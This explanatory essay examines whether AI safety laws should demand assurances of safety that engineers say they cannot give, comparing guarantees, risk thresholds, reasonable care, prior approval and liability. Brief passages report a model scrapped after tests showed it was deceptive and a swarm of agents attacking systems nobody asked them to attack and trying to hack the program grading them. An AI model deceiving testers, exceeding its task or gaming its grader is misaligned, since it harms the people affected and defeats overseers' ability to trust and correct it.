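# Should AI rules demand safety assurances that engineers say they cannot give?

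## What the dispute is about

Engineers, companies and officials disagree about whether AI safety rules should require an assurance of safety that engineers do not know how to give. Opponents say such a rule amounts to a ban. Supporters answer that nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines are put into use only after someone has shown that they are safe, and that an AI developer who cannot do the same should not release the product. The dispute mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

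Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, set out most of the dispute while answering questions at a January 2026 webinar of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. He wanted regulators to set numerical limits on risk that get stricter as the harm gets worse. For example, a system that impersonates a human once a month might be tolerable, but the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million per year. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a written summary of the session, he gave the companies' reply as "We don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk", and remarked that this "wouldn't go down too well" for a nuclear power station, a medicine, a building or an aeroplane.

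The companies' half of that exchange is a critic's paraphrase. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more guarded admission when he warned that AI systems which help to build their successors could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slower gains in capability and outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company. Like Russell, David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, compared AI with older industries. He argued in The Atlantic in October 2026 that AI companies should copy the layered safeguards of aviation and nuclear power, as Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reported. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quoted the call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". A company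 could meet that demand through its engineering practice without calculating a probability.

The two sides are closer on the technical facts than their tone suggests. Summarizing the views of 75 experts in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that developers have various methods to assess and reduce risk, all of them limited, and can explain only very poorly why a model produces a given output. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, wrote that better tools to measure AI safety are urgently needed. Russell also accepts that nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk. The two sides disagree about who should bear the consequences of that ignorance.

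### Trained models and designed machines

The ignorance comes from the way developers make these systems. An engineer who designs a pump or an aircraft engine begins with a specification, divides the machine into parts and gives each part a job. The engineer knows from physics and past testing how each part behaves and how often it breaks, and can use this to work out a good deal about the whole machine. Russell's written evidence to the US Senate, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), describes most of the history of AI in similar terms. Researchers broke intelligence into components, worked out the mathematics of each, and could usually predict what a change to the design would do.

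A neural network is a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one as a language model, developers run a program that predicts the next word in a vast body of text, measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next prediction. Russell puts the number of these adjustments in the quintillions. The developers then train the network on sample conversations, and after that on people's rankings of its answers. They choose the data, the size of the network and the measure of success, but nobody decides what any particular parameter is for, and the finished model's behaviour is learned. Russell says that companies have "grown" such systems, a word that Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reported from a talk in Munich.

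A safety engineer has no parts list from which to work out how the system might fail. Anyone with the file can look at every parameter, but in 2023 Russell called the internals "largely impossible to understand". Good average performance is a poor substitute for that understanding. Russell's research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player, and found that an average player could beat them with a legal but unusual style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent. Further training can make a behaviour less likely, but does not rule it out. Training ChatGPT on human judges' rankings made harmful answers rarer but did not eliminate them.

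There is also no agreed description of what a general-purpose model must never do. In a 2026 Handelsblatt interview, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, Russell said that companies should have to prove their systems safe, but conceded that "safe" is hard to define for AI and fairly easy for an aircraft.

### From guarantee to procedure

A law that requires safety can require several quite different things. Suppose, for example, a developer wants to release a new model with broad knowledge of biology, and legislators fear it might help someone make a pathogen. Russell told the Senate about an experiment with students at MIT in which chatbots, within an hour, suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and gave practical advice on obtaining them.

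**A guarantee of safety** is a claim that a specified harm cannot occur under stated conditions. The developer would have to show that no user could get useful help with that harm from the model, however they worded or disguised the request. Testing does not establish this. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?*, an essay on how to justify safety claims, describes an AI agent that passes 10,000 tests without leaking a confidential record. People draw different conclusions from that result: that they saw no failure, that the agent passed its evaluation, that it will not leak in use, or that it cannot leak. Each conclusion needs stronger evidence than the one before it. The last requires a property that holds in every case, which training does not provide.

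**A risk threshold** is a stated level of risk, often a yearly probability, above which the law forbids an activity. Legislators might say that the chance of an outbreak caused by the model's help must stay below one in a million a year, the figure that Koch reports Russell giving for the risk of a nuclear meltdown that society accepts. The developer would then have to estimate how many people will try, what share of them will get past the safeguards, and how often the help will turn a failed attempt into a successful one:

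expected outbreaks per year = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share of those that succeed because of the help

If, to use invented figures, there are 1,000 attempts a year and one success for every 1,000 people helped, the safeguards must fail in no more than one attempt in a million. By the usual statistical rule, 10,000 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Those tests would also have to resemble what real attackers will do, and attackers, unlike earthquakes, look for gaps the testers missed. The figures for the number of attempts and the success rate would be little better than guesses. Russell says companies do not know how to meet this kind of requirement.

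**Reasonable assurance** is a legal standard of well-founded confidence, short of certainty, that a safety requirement is met. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, included it for a time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill's text said the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The developer of the biology model might show that specialists had spent weeks trying to extract help and had obtained little beyond what textbooks contain. A reviewer would judge whether that evidence justified confidence. The standard sets no numerical threshold, but the developer would fail if the specialists had obtained real help, however diligent the testing was.

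**Reasonable care** is a legal standard that requires a developer to take the precautions a prudent developer would take, whatever the outcome. A court would ask whether the developer consulted biologists, tested the model before release, fixed the faults found in testing and protected the model from theft. A developer who did all this has complied, even if a determined user later gets past the safeguards. Courts have applied the standard for centuries, and Brookings notes that it already binds AI developers through tort law, the law of civil wrongs. The final version of the California bill replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. Brookings, whose commentary is sympathetic to the bill, expected the change to make safety less rigorous and the law more certain.

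**A published procedure** is the least that a law can require. The developer publishes how it will test for biological misuse and what it will do about the results. Even if the law also requires the developer to follow this procedure, a developer that has set lax tests can comply by running them. But publication lets outsiders criticise the procedure and hold the company to it.

People in this dispute often attack one of these standards when the bill they are discussing contains another. Critics of the California bill objected that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" the safety of every possible use, which a group of Caltech researchers called "virtually impossible". Brookings agrees that this is impossible, but at the time of the Caltech letter the bill required reasonable assurance.

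### Three meanings of "infeasible"

A company that says it cannot comply with a safety rule may be making any of three claims, and each calls for a different response.

When engineers say they cannot give an assurance, they may mean that nobody can make the system safe. This is a claim about technical feasibility, which is whether existing or foreseeable engineering can do something, regardless of cost. Some of the industry's critics also hold this view. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* attributes the idea in its title to Russell, who was commenting on OpenAI's decision to scrap a model, planned for release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive. If the claim is true, a strict rule amounts to a ban on systems of this kind, and legislators have to ask whether they want one.

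Or the company may mean that it cannot demonstrate safety to an outsider, even if the model is safe. The biology model might never give anyone effective help, perhaps because what it learned about the crucial steps is wrong, but its developer could not prove this to a regulator. A few bad results were enough to stop the release of the scrapped OpenAI model, but no number of good results would have established that it was safe. If this is the obstacle, research on measurement may remove it, and a regulator might reasonably delay a release until it does.

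The remaining possibility is that developers could comply but would have to give up too much. The developer of the biology model could strip the relevant material out of the training data, admit only vetted laboratories as customers, or test for three more years. These steps are possible, but they would mean losing money, usefulness or a lead over competitors. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made an argument of this type in September 2026, when he said that the United States cannot pause because China will not, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His concern was the loss of strategic position. A government can decide to accept some or all of such a loss, an option it does not have when the obstacle is technical.

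The statement "We don't know how to comply" can express either of the first two claims, and is sometimes used to hide the third. Whether it is true also depends on the standard. Every developer of a frontier model could meet a requirement to publish a procedure today, but not a requirement to guarantee that its model will never help to make a pathogen.

### Approval before use and penalties after harm

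A law must also specify when the authorities step in. Under prior approval, nobody may use a product until an authority has accepted evidence that it is safe. Aircraft are the usual example. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Russell's published reply to Amodei, quotes Russell as saying that a new aircraft enters service only after it passes its tests and the government certifies it, even if that takes more than a year.

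The alternative is to allow the product's release and penalise the developer if the product does harm, through fines, lawsuits or removal from the market. AI companies already face such suits. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described new ones over loss of control of AI systems. The California bill moved in the same direction before the veto. An earlier version would have let the state's attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. The final version allowed a suit only once critical harm was imminent or had happened.

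Penalties have a practical advantage here, because a court that can see the damage does not need to predict it. They work best on harms that are small, frequent and easy to trace, and the pathogen case is none of these. An outbreak could cost far more than any company could pay, and investigators might never connect it with a chatbot conversation. Prior approval could stop such a model from being released, but the authority would have to judge evidence that experts themselves do not know how to read, and it would hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones. The claim that assurances are infeasible is therefore a much more serious objection to prior approval than to penalties.

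The two arrangements differ in who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and loses if it is missing. Prior approval puts the burden on the developer. In a lawsuit after harm, the injured person or the state usually carries it. This difference may matter little when evidence is plentiful, but it can decide the case for frontier models. If nobody can show either that the biology model is safe or that it is dangerous, whoever carries the burden loses. Russell told the Senate that the provider must show that a system meets the safety criteria, and added, "If that's not possible, so be it."

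Who bears the burden of proof is a separate choice from how strict the safety standard is. A legislature could require developers to prove, before release, only that they took reasonable care. It could also set a strict risk threshold and leave the state to prove that a model exceeds it.

Most AI law in force in late 2026 requires developers to document how they manage risk and to disclose certain information about it to the public or the authorities. Developers largely decide how much residual risk, the risk left after all required precautions, is acceptable. In the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, the federal administration has largely resisted binding rules, as Axios reported in September.

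## The case against requiring what engineers cannot deliver

Opponents of a legal duty to assure the safety of AI models make five claims. A law should not order anyone to do the impossible. The maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee what other people will do with it. A standard that nobody can meet becomes either a ban or a rule that officials enforce selectively. A safety certificate that isn't based on a sound test gives the public false confidence. And keeping a useful technology off the market also does harm.

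Few opponents make all five claims, and the claims do not all support the same rule. Much of the argument comes from the 2024 campaign against the California bill. The bill's critics included Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, along with venture capitalists, start-ups and much of the technology industry (Fortune, 2024). These critics wrote mainly about unforeseeable users and lost innovation. Academics gave the fullest version of the claim about certificates a few months after the veto.

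### Commanding the impossible

Roman lawyers had a maxim that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave it its best-known modern defence in *The Morality of Law* (1964), where he imagined a king called Rex who tries to make laws and fails in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) reproduces the list, in which the sixth mistake is to enact rules that "require conduct beyond the powers of the affected party". Fuller thought this was worse than bad policy. Law guides people who can understand a rule and follow it, so a rule that nobody can follow fails as law. In a passage in Catholic University's *Lon Fuller on “The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality”*, he wrote that ordering a person to do the impossible conveys "your indifference to his powers of self-determination".

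Fuller also explained why well-meaning legislators make this mistake. A good teacher sometimes stretches pupils by asking for more than they can manage, then praises what they achieve, but an official cannot do that. When someone breaks an impossible rule, the official must either punish a person who could not comply or ignore the breach and weaken respect for the law. This is a problem for any technology-forcing rule, which deliberately demands more than current technology can deliver so that industry will improve it.

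Opponents of the California bill made the objection more plainly. The business lobby CalChamber (2024) called the bill's standards "at times infeasible". The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, objected to "technically infeasible requirements" in its *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The Caltech researchers who thought it impossible to prove every use safe also wrote of "burdensome and unrealistic regulations", as quoted in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*.

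Yet the law often holds people responsible for things they could not have prevented. Under strict liability, a firm that uses explosives pays for the damage even if it took every precaution. Under some criminal laws, a court may likewise convict a shopkeeper who sold adulterated food with no way of knowing it was adulterated. Fuller accepted strict liability for blasting because he saw it as a price on a dangerous activity, known to the firm before it starts, and not as an order to blast without causing damage. He was much more critical of strict criminal liability, whose defenders trusted prosecutors to pursue only the real wrongdoers.

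A legislature could treat AI developers like blasting firms and make them pay for any harm their models cause, without ordering them to build a harmless model. A rule against releasing an unproven model doesn't demand the impossible either, since a developer can obey it by not releasing the model. Fuller's principle therefore counts against a narrower kind of law, one that orders developers to guarantee safety and punishes them as wrongdoers when they fail.

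### Makers and users

In April 2024, Jeremy Howard, who created a widely used library for training AI models, sent a personal submission to the legislators behind California's SB-1047. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* compares a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose creator cannot ensure that nobody ever uses it to do harm. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) makes the same point with an electric motor, which may end up in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. An inspector who looks only at the motor cannot tell which. Ng credits the idea that safety is a property of applications to two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI safety is not a model property* (2024).

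AI systems that act through other software are even harder to predict. Stoica (2026) argued in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* that a regulator who certifies a model before release would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool the model might use and every setting it might work in. Some of those tools will not exist when the model is certified. Ion Stoica is a Berkeley professor and a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Anyscale, so he knows the technology well and has a commercial interest in the outcome.

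The AI Alliance pointed to an example in the bill as it then stood. A developer could escape some duties by showing that a model had no hazardous capability. But a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had trained the model further, and further training can add almost any capability. The developer also had to show this before the model's initial training. Ng pointed out that nobody knew how to stop users from removing the safety training from a downloadable model, and that cleverly worded prompts could get harmful answers even from models kept on the company's own servers.

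Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why this problem is new for regulators. An evaluator can test a system that only screens job applicants on past cases with known outcomes, and another evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model may screen applicants but also write children's stories, legal documents and computer code, and each use has its own dangers. These uses share little except technical features of the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Those features are easy to measure but predict harm poorly. Rules based on them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

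The comparison with motors is weak in one respect, however, because a model can supply the dangerous knowledge itself, such as how to grow a pathogen, while a motor contributes nothing to the design of a bomb. The model's developer also chose the training data and decided which requests the model should refuse. In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some precautions make sense in the model and others in the product or the place of use, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

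The California bill dealt with a short list of catastrophes, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage. It also did not require developers to foresee every use. A coalition letter from Chilson, Stout and colleagues (2024) objected, like the Caltech researchers, to a guarantee that the bill never demanded. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to members of Congress from one of the bill's sponsoring groups, Gandhi pointed to two further limits. Developers had to be able to shut down only the models they still controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying an open model took over responsibility for it.

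Developers cannot foresee every use of their systems, which is a good argument against demanding a guarantee that covers all uses. It is a much weaker argument against requiring them to test for a few known and very dangerous abilities, even though the tests may be poor.

### A ban in effect

Ng wrote that if a law made motor manufacturers liable for every bomb, they would either close or make motors too small to be useful. Howard expected that only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could create tools with that kind of liability. The AI Alliance thought the bill would effectively end the release of large open models, because a developer cannot shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. In June 2024 LeCun asked whether the bill would end California's technology industry, according to The Nation (2024). He also thought the danger largely imaginary, in which case the public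 would gain almost nothing from the bill.

The other possible result is selective enforcement. If every developer is in breach, an official can choose whom to pursue, perhaps for political reasons, and the developers know it. Context Fund feared such abuse because the bill left key terms uncertain, but the governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. The fear also applies at least as well to vague standards as to strict ones, since "reasonable care", which developers find easier to accept, leaves officials and courts far more discretion than a numerical limit does.

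Some supporters of strict rules do not see a ban as an objection. Russell accepts that some systems would stay off the market ("so be it"). The California bill was also narrower than its critics' examples suggest. It applied only to models that cost at least $100 million, according to VentureBeat, which excluded students and most start-ups.

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, doubts that such a ban could work. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), a working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, names three constraints on any attempt to restrain the development of more capable models.

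One constraint is what Koonin calls the verification problem. Inspectors can find a nuclear weapons programme because it needs enrichment plants, rare materials and test sites, which satellites and seismic monitors can detect. A biological weapons programme is harder to find but still needs laboratories, trials and perhaps DNA made to order. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks from outside like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. The next constraint is self-interest. Koonin points to decades of climate agreements that governments signed and then failed to honour when the costs became clear. He expects them to comply even less with limits on AI, which also brings military power. Finally, he thinks voters would not accept restraint for long because AI's benefits are so broad. Strict rules would then slow the countries that obey them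 but not their rivals.

His argument is about enforcement and strategic disadvantage, so it would apply even if engineers knew exactly how to make a model safe. A government can control what companies sell at home without controlling development everywhere. A medicines regulator, for example, can keep an untested drug out of local pharmacies even though it has no power over most of the world's laboratories. Koonin replies that a laboratory unhappy with its supervisor could relocate. Gandhi answered similar warnings by saying that the California law would apply to every company doing business in the state, wherever it was based.

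Koonin has the stronger argument on downloadable models. In a second letter about the bill, the House Science Committee Democrats observed that if California restricted the release of a modified model, Californians could still download it from someone who published it in another state.

### What makes a test worth trusting

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful argument that a certificate for an AI model would be empty. Gabriel Stanovsky, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, wrote it with colleagues in computer science and law. In other industries, the paper argues, a safety tester observes a few cases and draws a conclusion about many others, which requires a theory of what causes what.

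Crash tests are their simplest example. American regulators crash cars mostly at 35 miles an hour (56 km/h), and the European assessment programme does so at 50 km/h. Newton's second law relates the force on a body to its mass and acceleration:

force = mass × acceleration

In a slower crash the car decelerates less sharply, and the force on it is smaller. A car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should therefore protect them at 30 km/h or 40 km/h as well, although nobody has tested those speeds. Medicine has its own theories. For many drugs, doctors calculate a dose from body weight:

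dose = patient's weight × dose per kilogram

Because of the formula, researchers know to include patients of different weights in a trial, and doctors know which future patients the results apply to. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that such theories are incomplete, and approved drugs still have side effects that nobody can explain. But the tests are based on the best causal account that scientists have.

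Deep learning, the method behind all current language models, has no comparable account. Nobody specifies which input features matter, and training strengthens any pattern that improves the score, including coincidences in the data. Researchers have found one model that tended to answer "yes" to any question containing the words "Do you see a", and another that described every sports picture as people playing tennis. A third classified any text containing the word "cat" as contradicting the statement it was compared with.

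Stanovsky and colleagues then imagine a talking toy that runs on a chatbot. A regulator wants the toy to refuse dangerous requests and writes six questions to test it. In the three that count as dangerous, a child asks for help building a bomb, writing the script of a play about bomb-building, and finding a recipe for "explosive bomb cakes". The three safe ones are about putting up a tent, brainstorming a school play and baking a chocolate cake. The toy passes by refusing the dangerous requests and answering the others.

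But all three dangerous questions happen to contain the word "help", and none of the safe ones does. The toy may have learned only to refuse sentences with that word. If so, it will answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb", and presumably refuse one who asks for help with spelling homework. The test result is the same whether the toy has learned to recognise danger or just the word "help".

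The regulator can repair this test by adding a dangerous question without "help". But the three dangerous questions also share the word "bomb", so a toy that relies on that word would pass the improved test and might then explain how to make a poison. Nobody can list all the shortcuts that a network with billions of parameters may have learned, so nobody knows which questions to add. With a car, a tester knows from physics that the faster crash is the harder one. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that no benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), however long, can show how a model will behave in future.

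They answer several objections. Many people find that chatbots work well for them, but one person's habits cover a tiny part of what other users will try. Cars and drugs also fail unexpectedly, but scientists can then correct the theory and improve the tests, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. People are unpredictable too, and the law still governs them, but punishment cannot reform a model. Collecting test questions from real use does not solve the problem, because developers adjust their models until they pass, and a model can pass by exploiting quirks of the questions. Publishing the training data and the design would still not explain why the model gives a particular answer, and no one can mathematically prove that a large network has the properties that matter.

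Others have reached similar conclusions. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" and that developers lacked the standardised evaluations the bill relied on. In a statement that CalChamber quoted, academics from seven University of California campuses and two other universities called capability assessment "unscientific". Koonin warned that rules that promise complete control over AI development would produce "the illusion of safety without substance".

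Stanovsky and colleagues go too far in saying that the size of a test makes no difference. By the same statistical rule as for the biology model, a large random sample of children's real conversations with the toy would put a limit on its failure rate in similar conversations, whatever was happening inside the network. Drug trials depend on such sampling as well as on pharmacology. The six-question test fails partly because it is tiny and someone wrote the questions by hand. Sampling stops working when use changes or when people deliberately search for failures, and both happen to chatbots all the time. The argument is therefore convincing for novel and hostile uses, but less so for a narrow product in steady use.

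The argument also leaves out the value of a failed test. If a toy explains bomb-making during a trial, the regulator has enough evidence to reject it. A law that requires testing can therefore keep some dangerous products off the market, even if a pass proves little. The risk of false confidence then depends largely on the wording of the certificate, which could list the tests a product has passed without calling it safe.

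Gandhi replied to Lofgren that society need not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk, and that leading companies had already promised the White House to carry out such tests. The promise shows that the tests are possible, which Stanovsky and colleagues do not deny, but not that the tests predict behaviour. An analysis for the California Assembly quoted the International AI Safety Report on the dilemma that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

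Stanovsky and colleagues would still regulate AI. They cite thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, as an example of what happens when a society relies on punishing harm after it occurs. They would divide AI uses into two tiers. In dangerous uses, such as medical devices and border control, a human would have to approve every decision and take responsibility for it, however well the model had scored on any test. In uses where society can tolerate mistakes, such as games and spam filters, the product would carry a warning label like the one on cigarettes.

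This would be stricter than many certification schemes, because no test result would allow a model to act alone in a high-risk role. Stanovsky and colleagues admit that the human might approve the model's actions without scrutiny. Their proposal also deals mainly with malfunctions, and human approval is no protection against a user who wants to make a pathogen.

### The cost of going without

Refusing to approve a product also harms people, however good the tests are. Ng's hypothetical liability law for motors might prevent some guided bombs, but it would also take dialysis machines away from patients. Koonin lists drug discovery, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and higher crop yields among the benefits a country would lose or delay by restraining AI. People who would have benefited from an unreleased product rarely know it, so they seldom complain to the regulator.

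Some of the lost benefits concern safety. According to CalChamber's summary of her views, Li argued that students and university researchers need open models to study, and that restrictions would widen the gap between them and the large companies. Howard expected that less openness would leave fewer outsiders looking for faults and concentrate control in a few firms, whose failures would then affect everyone. Rules can also keep products out of a region. Lofgren cited Meta's decision not to release some of its advanced models in Europe because of the rules there.

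These losses count, but a country that releases a useful model two years late still gets most of the benefit, whereas it cannot recall a pathogen. For a patient who dies in the meantime, the loss is permanent too, so the comparison depends on how large the benefits are and how likely the disaster is. Neither side has good figures. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, dismissed the catastrophic harms in the California bill as "theoretical" because nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties. The benefits of an unreleased model are equally theoretical. Models already on the market would usually remain there, so a rule for new ones sacrifices only the improvement they would have brought.

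Koonin uses the benefits mainly to predict that doctors, farmers and patients will make sustained restraint politically impossible. He may be right, but an unpopular policy can still be justified.

### What the opponents would accept

Howard would regulate the use of AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but not the development of models. Ng, writing in TIME, cited laws against non-consensual deepfake pornography as a successful example of this approach. Koonin does not object to rules on use either. Instead of requiring approval before release, he would require the leading developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. That body could require changes. He also wants public funding for research into how neural networks work, because progress there would make oversight easier.

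Stoica proposes an AI Safety Management System. Independent assessors would continuously monitor how a system behaves in real use, and obligations would grow with the system's autonomy and the number of people it affects. Developers who monitor in good faith, disclose incidents and repair faults quickly would get some legal protection. Stoica compares this with how the state treats people. Everyone is capable of crime, but the state punishes harmful acts and supervises risky occupations rather than imprisoning everyone as a precaution.

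Stoica's comparison supports more prior approval than his headline suggests. Two of his examples are driving and medicine, and the state makes drivers and doctors pass exams before they start. He partly accepts this, since he would keep testing before release as a baseline. Like penalties after harm, his system would suit small, frequent faults better than the pathogen case. A developer who has published a model for download also can't monitor its use or recall it.

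## The case for requiring proof of safety before deployment

Supporters of prior approval point to industries that already require it. In July 2023 Stuart Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that governments had regulated nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches with reasonable success. In each case, Russell wrote, the product "must demonstrably meet specified safety criteria before it can be deployed or sold". Russell accepted that this would keep a product off the market if its provider could not show that it met the criteria.

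Russell chose sandwiches partly as a joke, because food safety experts had told him that far more rules apply to sandwiches than to AI. The comparison fits poorly with requiring proof of safety before deployment, since nobody approves a sandwich recipe before the shop sells it. The owner gets permits, trains staff and allows inspections, which is a much lighter burden than certifying a new aircraft. For AI, Russell wants both licences for companies and criteria for each system. The food trade does support his case in one way, since some 50,000 new restaurants open in the US every year even though each needs about ten permits.

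At the January 2026 webinar he answered the companies with a story about an aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building aeroplanes. In Stellar Moments' summary, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, asks for safety standards, and the companies reply that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work. The birds keep eating passengers or dropping them in the ocean, and the companies disclaim liability.

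When a company cannot give a safety assurance, Russell concludes that it has chosen the wrong way to build its product, while opponents of strict rules conclude that the rule is too demanding. He suggested that training "a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" may not be a feasible method for systems that need guarantees. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagrees with Russell about the solution but accepts much of his account of the problem. *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026) reported Amodei's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

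The regulator's job is easier in this story than it would be with AI, however. People can see the birds eating passengers, so the FAA could ground them on their record without knowing how they work. People also rode horses for thousands of years, though nobody had designed them. Horses throw and kick their riders, but a bad horse hurts only a few people, and everyone knew roughly how often it happened. Not knowing how something works is tolerable when it has a long record and can do only limited harm. Russell's case therefore depends at least as much on the size of the worst outcome, and the lack of any record of it, as on AI being a black box.

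### A rule that anyone can obey

Fuller's objection to impossible laws applies to some safety rules and not to others. Compare two that a legislature might write:

Make the system safe.

If you deploy the system, first show that it is safe.

A developer may be unable to obey a rule that requires it to prove its system safe, however hard it tries. But it can always obey a rule that requires this proof only if it deploys the system, because it can choose not to deploy. When companies say they do not know how to comply with the second kind of rule, they mean that they do not know how to comply and also sell the product.

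The conditional form is a good answer to Fuller, but it shows only that the rule doesn't command the impossible. A law against releasing any model until its developer had squared the circle would also be easy to obey, by releasing nothing, and it would be absurd. Whether the rule is wise depends on how well its criteria identify real danger and on what people lose when a product doesn't meet them.

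The argument also assumes that a developer can still choose not to deploy. Once a model is in use, the nearest equivalent is to withdraw it. Russell told the Senate that a provider should immediately withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably, and perhaps pay a fine. He also proposed a termination obligation, requiring every provider to have a demonstrably effective way to shut down a system and all its copies. A company can shut down a model on its own servers, although this will hurt customers who have built their work around it. It cannot shut down copies that thousands of people have downloaded. An order to recall them would demand the impossible, which Fuller condemned in a law, so a rule for downloadable models has to take effect before they are published.

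Russell accepted in the same testimony that policing the spread of software "seems to be essentially impossible". He would police the chips instead, because only a few factories can make advanced ones. Computers would run only programs that come with evidence of safety, whereas today they run any program they don't recognise as malicious. At first the chip might only check for the digital signature of an authorised producer, as web browsers already do. Later each program would come with a mathematical proof of its safety, which the chip could check quickly. According to Stellar Moments, the hardware and security specialists he has consulted are reasonably optimistic. But nobody can yet write such a proof for a large neural network, so for now the chips could confirm little more than who had approved a model.

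### Before the model exists

Some dangers arise before a model is released. In September 2026 Amodei described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Developers grade agents during training and testing, when a rule about release does not yet apply.

Two proposals would therefore make developers produce their evidence earlier. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) sets out one, written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain by Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. The plan demands affirmative safety, which means positive evidence that a system is safe rather than a lack of evidence that it is dangerous. It sorts models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Below a danger threshold, developers would carry on as before. Above it, they would have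 to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Above a second threshold of 10²⁴ operations, roughly the scale of ChatGPT at the time, only a single international laboratory could build models.

Miotti suggests that a company might offer evidence, for example, that it understands how the system reaches its conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people of its own accord, or that breaking through the safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Testers could try to measure the last of these, but the others are research problems, and Miotti concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Like Russell, he takes this as a reason to worry about the systems, not to drop the demand.

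In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes licences in tiers. Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Developers of weak systems would only have to notify the authorities, while those in the top tier would need quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before they started to build. The strictest rules would apply to systems that are highly autonomous, very general and very capable all at once. Anyone who built one would be liable for all the harm it caused, even without negligence, unless they had first made an accepted safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for its use. Aguirre would not exempt downloadable models, and he would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. He would cap training at 10²⁷ operations. That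 is a thousand times Miotti's limit, which every frontier model on the market now exceeds.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute also published a much shorter statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Like Russell's rule, the statement makes permission depend on safety, but it relies on broad agreement among scientists instead of a regulator's approval. The demand for public support goes further than aviation rules, which require a manufacturer to prove that a new aircraft is safe but not that the public wants it.

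All these early checks, unlike a check on release, could stop developers from gathering the evidence needed to pass them. Much of the evidence used to certify an aircraft comes from test pilots flying prototypes. If nobody may build an AI model until someone has shown that it is safe, the evidence may never appear. Amodei makes this argument about the 2023 proposals to pause AI. He thinks a pause then would have achieved little, because the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". He calls current models a gold mine for safety research.

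Miotti's proposed international laboratory is meant to get round this. Its researchers could build and study systems that companies are not allowed to build, working on an isolated network with strict limits on access. Governments have not created the laboratory, which they would need to do before this work could begin.

### The safety car and the certificate

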